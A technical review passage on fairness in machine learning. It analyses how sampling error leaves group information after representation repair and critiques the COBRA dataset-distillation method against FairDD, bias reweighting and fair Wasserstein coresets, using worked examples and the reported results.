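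Keeping records local does not guarantee privacy, because the algorithm limits what the holders send but not what someone can infer from it. Lin and Ruszczyński warn that the coordinator may be able to infer a holder's distribution, especially if the candidates cover the data well and the weights are very unequal. If one holder has 70% of the weight, the barycentre will often resemble that holder's data.

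Two other obstacles remain to using the algorithm for fairness. It averages one distribution per data holder, but a hospital usually treats members of every group, so the average of the hospitals' distributions is not the average of the groups'. The candidates are also harder to choose in many dimensions. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. Lin and Ruszczyński suggest drawing candidates from an approximate model of the data instead, but they tested the algorithm only in two dimensions and not on a fairness problem.

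### How sampling error becomes disparity

Li and colleagues bound the disparity that remains among new people after a repair fitted to samples. In their method, the squared W₂ distance between two repaired groups is at most the sum of two kinds of error. One comes from the smoothing in kernel regression and disappears as the bandwidth h approaches zero. The other is proportional to

W₂²(population, sample) / h⁴

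for each group. The factor of 1/h⁴ arises because, with a small bandwidth, a slight difference between two people can send them to very different destinations. Li and colleagues recommend a small h, but halving it multiplies this part of the bound by 16.

The squared distance between sample and population also shrinks slowly in many dimensions. The general bound that Li and colleagues cite is proportional to n^(−2/k) for n people and k dimensions, if k is more than 4. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many people in 10 dimensions and 2⁶⁴ times as many in 128. This is a worst case, and the distance shrinks much faster for data that lie close to a surface of few dimensions.

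Sampling error is largest for small groups, but an overall measure of unfairness, such as mutual information, may barely reflect it. One of Li and colleagues' bounds weights each group's error by its population share, so a group that makes up 1% of the population adds only 1% of its error to the bound.

A simple example shows how much a probe could learn. Suppose two groups have normally distributed representations with 128 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The groups differ only in their means, so we estimate each mean from a sample and shift the groups to a common one. If the samples contain 110 and 10,000 people, the true means of the repaired groups will typically still be

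√(128/110 + 128/10,000) ≈ 1.08

apart. The best probe can then identify a new person's group with a balanced accuracy of about 71%. With a single coordinate, the remaining difference would be about 0.1 and the best probe would reach only 52%. The means of the two samples coincide exactly after the repair, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

This difference would hardly affect most classifiers either. A classifier trained to predict something other than group membership usually relies on another direction, along which the groups' means typically differ by only about 0.1. If it accepts half of the larger group, its acceptance rate for the smaller group will typically differ by about 4 percentage points. An experiment that measures only such a classifier can therefore miss the leakage.

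More elaborate repairs require even more estimation. The affine repair needs an invertible covariance matrix for each group, but data from 110 people cannot provide one in 128 dimensions without a further assumption or adjustment. Releasing fewer coordinates reduces the problem but loses some useful information. With 10 coordinates instead of 128, the best probe in the example would reach only about 56%.

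## Averaging group representations in dataset distillation

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains models about as well. For example, 100 synthetic images might replace the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. This compression can easily lose information about small groups, and a model trained on the synthetic set cannot recover it. Moslemi and colleagues presented COBRA (Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 to address this problem. COBRA matches the synthetic data to an average of the groups' mean representations.

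### Why the usual target follows the largest group

Training a model on every candidate synthetic set would take too long, so many methods compare a statistic of the real data with the same statistic of the synthetic data. Let φ(x) be a vector that a neural network computes from an image x. For each class, such a method averages φ over the real images to get a target and over the synthetic images to get Φ_S. It then changes the pixels of the synthetic images to bring Φ_S closer to the target.

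The methods differ in what φ is. In distribution matching (DM), φ(x) is the image's representation in a network with random weights, and the method repeats the comparison over many such networks. In gradient matching (DC), φ(x) is the gradient of the training loss, which describes how the image would change the network's weights. IDC also matches gradients, while CAFE matches features from intermediate layers.

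Suppose group a has the mean Φ_a and makes up a share π_a of the class. The class average counts every image equally, so the target is Σ π_aΦ_a. With squared error, the loss is

½‖Φ_S − Σ π_aΦ_a‖²

and its gradient with respect to Φ_S is Φ_S − Σ π_aΦ_a. This is zero only when Φ_S equals the size-weighted mean of the group means.

Because the shares sum to 1, the difference between group a's mean and this target is Σ π_a′(Φ_a − Φ_a′), summed over the other groups a′. By the triangle inequality, the distance is at most

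Σ π_a′‖Φ_a − Φ_a′‖

A group can therefore be far from the target only if the other groups are distant from it and make up much of the class. The bound is exact for two groups but can be loose for more, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if three groups at 0, 5 and 10 make up 25%, 50% and 25% of a class, the target is 5. The middle group's distance from the target is zero, but its bound is 2.5.

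In a summary for non-specialists, Moslemi and colleagues call this an upper bound on the fairness gap. The bound applies to a distance between vectors, not a difference in error rates. If two groups differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the trained classifier's output, a large distance between them does no harm.

### When distillation increases bias

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, tested three kinds of bias. For colour bias, they tinted 95% of the images of each digit with that digit's own colour, then tested the trained models on digits in random colours. Ordinary training on the biased data reduced accuracy by about 4 points compared with unbiased data. Training on ten distilled images per digit reduced it by over 50 points with all three distillation methods they tried. Misleading backgrounds had a similar effect.

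They give two reasons. The first is that colour is easy for a network to learn, so distillation concentrates on it. The second is that a set of ten images may contain no exceptions. If we drew ten images of a digit at random, all ten would have the usual colour 60% of the time.

The third bias paired each class with a type of image damage, such as noise or blur. Distillation reduced the loss of accuracy from this bias. Cui and colleagues suspect that each synthetic image blends many real ones, so the damage partly cancels out. This result contradicts the claim by Moslemi and colleagues that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data.

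The increase is also smaller in some settings. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used one synthetic image per class with four pretrained image models. On two datasets with misleading backgrounds, average accuracy was 48.3% and 79.0%, compared with 53.6% and 86.5% for the full data. These differences of 5 to 8 points also include the accuracy ordinarily lost to compression.

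### An equal-weight target

COBRA replaces the usual target with the vector m that minimises Σ d(Φ_a, m) over the groups, where d is a chosen distance. By default d is squared error, so for K groups the target is the average of group means

m* = (1/K) Σ Φ_a

With DM, m* is the mean of the uniform-weight Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' representations in that class, but the target contains nothing else from the barycentre. In the A/B example, two synthetic points at 44 and 46 match the target of 45 perfectly, as do two points at 0 and 90.

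*Dataset Distillation via the Wasserstein Metric* (2025), by contrast, computes an actual Wasserstein barycentre of the features from a pretrained classifier. It also matches other statistics for each class to preserve variation within the class. The method is designed for accuracy on high-resolution images.

The vector m* is also the mean of a balanced mixture, which pools equal numbers from every group without moving anyone. Both interpretations match the mean in a single network, but DM compares means in many random networks. A balanced mixture has the right mean in all of them, while a barycentre computed in one network's representation generally has the wrong mean in another's. The synthetic set should therefore resemble a balanced mixture, in which the groups remain distinct. Moslemi and colleagues' published images fit this. On digits with coloured backgrounds, ordinary DM gives each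 digit almost a single background colour, while COBRA gives each digit a variety.

Under squared error, sampling all groups equally gives the same target m* as COBRA. For groups at 0, 1 and 10, both targets are 3.67. This undermines one of their arguments, that equal sampling is not enough because groups that lie close together still pull the target towards them. The same objection applies to COBRA.

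### Does the furthest group end up closer?

Moslemi and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, COBRA does not increase the largest distance from the target to any group. Let r be the vector from m* to the group furthest from m*, and let s be the vector from m* to the usual target. The condition is r·s ≤ 0, which means that the usual target does not lie in that group's direction. The furthest group's squared distance from the usual target is

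‖r − s‖² = ‖r‖² − 2r·s + ‖s‖²

Under the condition this is at least ‖r‖², so the usual target leaves at least one group as far away as COBRA's worst case.

The condition always holds with two groups, because both are equally far from the midpoint, while the usual target is closer to the larger group. It can fail with three or more groups, as in this example.

| Group's position | Share of the class | Distance from the usual target, 5 | Distance from COBRA's target, 3.67 |
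|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 45% | 5 | 6.33 |

The group furthest from COBRA's target is at 10, and the usual target lies in the same direction, so r·s is positive. COBRA increases the largest distance between a group and the target from 5 to 6.33. Its target is closer to the smallest group than the usual target is, but further from a group with 45% of the data.

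The experiment meant to confirm the theorem used two datasets with two groups each, a case where the result follows from arithmetic. CIFAR10-S contains ten types of object in colour or greyscale, and BFFHQ contains young and old faces of women and men. If the larger group makes up a share p of the data, the smaller group's distance from the usual target is p times the gap between the groups, and its distance from COBRA's target is half the gap. The first distance squared should therefore be 4p² times the second squared, which is 3.24 times for CIFAR10-S and 3.96 times for BFFHQ. The reported ratios range from 1.5 to 13.7. They can differ from the formula because the experiment trained a separate network on each method's synthetic data, and distances in different networks have different scales.

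### The same minimum as FairDD

COBRA's main competitor is the method of Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FairDD*. For each class, it adds up a separate loss for every group. With squared error, the least-squares identity gives

Σ ‖Φ_a − Φ_S‖² = K‖m* − Φ_S‖² + Σ ‖Φ_a − m*‖²

The second sum on the right does not depend on the synthetic images, so FairDD's loss is K times COBRA's plus a constant. The same images therefore minimise both losses, and the gradients differ only by a factor of K. Zhou and colleagues had already derived m* as their method's target.

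Moslemi and colleagues describe FairDD as averaging the group losses and object that its updates can still differ between groups. With squared error, averaging the losses would remove the factor K and make the two methods' updates identical.

FairDD and COBRA can differ when the distance is not squared error. According to Zhou and colleagues, IDC uses absolute error, for which FairDD's minimum is the median of the groups in each coordinate. They state that their theorem covers this case too, but the median generally differs from the mean. When a method compares gradients only by their direction, FairDD's minimum gives every group the same influence, while COBRA's average gives more to groups with longer gradients. These differences could matter for gradient matching, but they cannot explain a gap between FairDD and COBRA when both are used with DM, which uses squared error.

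### The reported results

Moslemi and colleagues distilled seven datasets to 10, 50 or 100 images per class, trained new networks on the distilled images, and averaged the results over ten runs. Five of the datasets have artificial groups, defined by attributes such as the colour of a digit or its background. The other two, BFFHQ and UTKFace, are used to classify age, with groups defined by gender and race respectively. The test sets contain equal numbers from each group.

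They measured disparity as the largest gap in accuracy between two groups within any one class. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with the model's accuracy in brackets, for 100 images per class.

| Dataset and method | No correction | FairDD | COBRA | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-S, DM | 82.87 (45.4%) | 25.17 (61.2%) | 9.37 (62.4%) | 48.96 (69.7%) |
| BFFHQ, DM | 63.47 (65.8%) | 22.53 (74.4%) | 7.87 (74.2%) | 64.00 (72.7%) |
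| UTKFace, DM | 48.83 (72.9%) | 31.00 (76.0%) | 32.33 (75.9%) | 43.60 (83.3%) |
| C-MNIST (BG), IDC | 100.00 (40.8%) | 14.82 (93.2%) | 41.79 (80.5%) | 10.30 (97.7%) |
| BFFHQ, IDC | 7.12 (51.1%) | 5.60 (50.2%) | 5.28 (50.9%) | 64.00 (72.7%) |

C-MNIST (BG) is the set of digits with coloured backgrounds. COBRA had less disparity than FairDD in 75 of the 84 combinations of dataset, size and method. Four of the nine combinations where it did worse used IDC on coloured digits, including the one in the table where it did much worse.

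The wins in the last row mean little, because all the models trained on distilled data are about as accurate there as guessing between two ages, and guessing treats all groups alike. COBRA also has lower disparity than the full-data model, but it uses group labels to balance the groups and the full-data model does not, so balanced training on the full data would be a fairer comparison.

Very small gaps are hard to interpret too. The coloured-digit test sets have about 100 images for each combination of digit and colour. Even if a model were 97% accurate on every combination, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 8 points. With DM and 50 images per class, COBRA's gap on C-MNIST (BG) was 7.5 and FairDD's was 8.5, so this test could not show which was better.

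The improvement over uncorrected distillation also held for other networks. Moslemi and colleagues distilled data with a small convolutional network, then trained that network and three larger ones on the distilled data. Averaged over the four networks, COBRA reduced the disparity from 70.8 to 14.3 on CIFAR10-S, from 55.2 to 11.5 on BFFHQ, and from 53.7 to 37.5 on UTKFace.

### Varying imbalance and separation

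In a further experiment on CIFAR10-S, the larger group's share rose from 60% to 85%. With DM and 50 images per class, this increased the disparity from 27 to 79 without correction, from 9 to 25 with FairDD and from 9 to 13 with COBRA. With training on the full data, the disparity rose from 14 to 53.

They then fixed the share at 80% and made the groups look increasingly different by shuffling colour channels, drawing lines, adding noise, and finally rotating the images and inverting their brightness. The disparity was zero when the groups were identical, and at the strongest setting it was 75 without correction and about 20 with either FairDD or COBRA. These changes also made the task harder, as accuracy on the full data fell from 87% to 63%.

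Another experiment isolated separation by adding a constant colour shift to the smaller group. Accuracy on the full data now stayed near 72%, and disparity near 51. As the shift grew, uncorrected DM's disparity rose from 61 to 68, which supports the idea that separation alone can worsen distillation. COBRA's disparity rose more, from 16 to 29, but remained much lower. Its rise is consistent with the geometry, since the midpoint between two groups gets further from both as they move apart.

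### What else could explain the gap with FairDD?

COBRA and FairDD have the same minimum with DM, so something else must explain the drop in disparity from 25.17 to 9.37. FairDD may have performed unusually badly in this comparison. For CIFAR10-S with 10, 50 and 100 images per class, Moslemi and colleagues report FairDD disparities of 25.58, 25.40 and 25.17. Zhou and colleagues report 31.75, 18.28 and 14.77, although both papers describe the same group shares, test set and measure.

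The difference affects the overall comparison. Across all 21 DM settings, COBRA's average disparity is 18.9, while FairDD's is 23.8 according to Moslemi and colleagues and 20.3 according to Zhou and colleagues. With the second set of figures, COBRA has lower disparity than FairDD in 14 settings instead of 20, and higher disparity in all three UTKFace settings.

Results also vary when the target stays the same. In a test using DM and ten images per class, Moslemi and colleagues replaced squared error with five other distances when computing the target. Their search for the minimum started at the mean of the groups. With two groups, this midpoint minimises the sum of distances for four of the five alternatives, so the search should stop there and leave the target unchanged. Yet the disparities for these four and the default ranged from 15.4 to 21.0 on CIFAR10-S, and from 15.7 to 30.0 on BFFHQ.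 The differences on these two datasets therefore probably do not come from the choice of distance, although Moslemi and colleagues conclude that the best distance depends on the dataset.

Their test with wrong group labels supports the same conclusion. They gave half of the training images an incorrect label, which with two groups is equivalent to assigning labels by tossing a coin. Both labelled groups then have the same composition, so COBRA's target is the usual size-weighted one. But COBRA's disparity on CIFAR10-S was 37.0, compared with 56.3 for uncorrected DM and 20.2 for COBRA with correct labels. More than half of the improvement remained when the labels carried no information. On C-MNIST (BG), which has ten groups, the wrong labels leave the majority colour with about 84% of the weight in the target, compared with 90% in the usual target, but the disparity was 17.9 instead of 100.

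Zhou and colleagues also took equal numbers of women and men from CelebA, so ordinary DM and FairDD had the same target. The largest gap was 14.3 for DM and 11.1 for FairDD.

Two details of the training could contribute. FairDD's gradients are K times as large, which has the same effect as a larger step size in plain gradient descent. The methods may also sample real images differently, since FairDD splits each batch by group while COBRA makes a separate pass for each group. In BFFHQ, the smaller group makes up 0.5% of each class, so a random batch of 256 images would contain none of its members 28% of the time, leaving FairDD with only the larger group to match. Testing the two losses on the same batches, with the step size adjusted for K, would show whether COBRA's formulation itself makes a difference.

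### Matching training trajectories

Moslemi and colleagues also adapted COBRA to trajectory matching, which is used to find synthetic data that change a network's weights in much the same way as training on real data does. Their version records one training trajectory on real data for each group, then averages the starting weights across groups and does the same for the final weights.

On CIFAR10-S, with ten images per class, this reduced disparity from 39.40 to 30.38 and raised accuracy from 26.36% to 36.32%. On BFFHQ, it reduced disparity from 32.96 to 9.12, but accuracy fell from 61.64% to 51.86%, which is close to chance.

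BFFHQ's composition may explain this, since about 99.5% of its young faces are women and 99.5% of its old faces are men. A network trained only on the women can therefore do well by always predicting "young", and one trained only on the men by always predicting "old". Averaging their weights need not produce a network that can distinguish young faces from old ones. Because networks trained on small groups tend to overfit, Zhou and colleagues did not apply FairDD to trajectory matching.

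### Missing labels and simpler remedies

COBRA requires a group label for each training image. To test what happens when many labels are missing, Moslemi and colleagues clustered the images by their pixels and gave each cluster its most common known label. The table shows the disparity with DM and ten images per class.

| Dataset | No correction | All labels known | 75% known | 5% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
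| C-MNIST, coloured digits | 100.0 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR10-S | 56.3 | 20.2 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| BFFHQ | 44.8 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 41.6 |

Clustering recovers colour fairly well, but on BFFHQ and CIFAR10-S most of the improvement disappears when a quarter of the labels are missing. Oddly, the CIFAR10-S result is worse with 75% of labels known than with random labels.

The method of Cui and colleagues needs no group labels. It gives less weight to images that have many close neighbours in a representation trained to pick up the bias, because it assumes that the dominant group forms dense clusters. With 50 images per digit, it raised DM's accuracy on coloured digits from 23.8% to 91.5%. Training on the distilled images with an existing bias-correction method reached only 53.7%. Zhou and colleagues point out that a small group can also form a dense cluster and so lose weight. They reimplemented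 the method and found a disparity of 34.8 on coloured digits, compared with 17.0 for FairDD.

Moslemi and colleagues compared COBRA with corrections before, during and after distillation. Using a fairer network to compute the representations left the disparity on C-MNIST (BG) at 100 with DM, because the larger groups still dominated the average. Fairer training on the finished synthetic set also left it at 100, probably because the set no longer contained enough information about the smaller groups.

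Reweighting the groups during distillation worked much better. With DM, it gave disparities of 25.6 on CIFAR10-S, 13.5 on C-MNIST (BG) and 14.1 on BFFHQ, compared with 20.2, 13.0 and 15.7 for COBRA. Similar results are to be expected, because weights that exactly cancel the group sizes turn the usual target into m*. COBRA was more accurate on BFFHQ, at 69.5% compared with 66.0%. With DC, reweighting was unstable on one dataset and did worse than COBRA on the other two.

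Too much reweighting reverses the bias. FairDD already counts groups equally, but Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing each group's loss by the group's size. In CIFAR10-S this puts 90% of the weight on the group with 10% of the images, the reverse of the usual target. With 50 images per class, this version had a disparity of 63.2, compared with 75.1 for ordinary DM and 18.3 for FairDD.

Equal weighting also takes longer because the network has to process each group separately. Moslemi and colleagues found that each step took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long with two groups, and 3.0 to 4.3 times as long with ten.

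### Does COBRA hide the group?

Moslemi and colleagues say that COBRA suppresses the group-specific components of a representation. Their direct evidence is a t-SNE plot for C-MNIST, in which the digits form compact clusters with the colours mixed inside them. Such a plot can look mixed even when a linear probe could separate the groups perfectly, as in the earlier example with 500 coordinates, and the paper reports no probe.

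The disparity results do not show whether the new model encodes colour, because a model could encode it and still recognise a digit equally well in every colour. Distillation changes the training examples but does not repair new inputs, so a red digit in the test set is still red when the model receives it.

Equal weights also do not give the groups a common distribution in the synthetic data. A model trained on digits with many different backgrounds learns that the background does not predict the digit. This may be why the disparity falls, and it works because the background colours remain visible.

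### Keeping the synthetic data close to the original

In *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) use the Wasserstein distance to build a coreset, a small weighted set of points that represents a larger dataset. They do this without computing a barycentre. Moslemi and colleagues describe coresets as selections of real data points, but this method creates synthetic ones.

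It chooses the points and their weights to minimise a single Wasserstein distance to the whole original dataset, including features, sensitive attribute and outcome. The fairness constraint applies to outcome rates. For every group s and outcome y, it requires

|P(Y = y | S = s) / P_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε

where P_T is a chosen target distribution of outcomes. If the target repayment rate is 50% and ε is 0.1, for example, between 45% and 55% of each group in the coreset must repay.

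The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the points fixed and finds the minimum-cost plan for transporting the original data to them, subject to the constraint. It then moves each point to reduce the transport cost under that plan. With squared distances and no constraint, the algorithm becomes k-means clustering.

Staying close to the original data helps preserve accuracy, but it gives large groups more influence because every original record counts equally. It also does not move the groups' features together, so a probe may still identify the groups. Xiong and colleagues report average disparity reductions of 53% compared with existing methods and 18% compared with those methods when they also repair the data beforehand.

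The coreset method equalises outcome rates in the training data, which encourages demographic parity, while COBRA averages the groups separately within each class, with the aim of making the model equally accurate for all of them. If the original outcome rates differ, a model trained on the coreset may therefore move towards equal acceptance rates but further from equalized odds.
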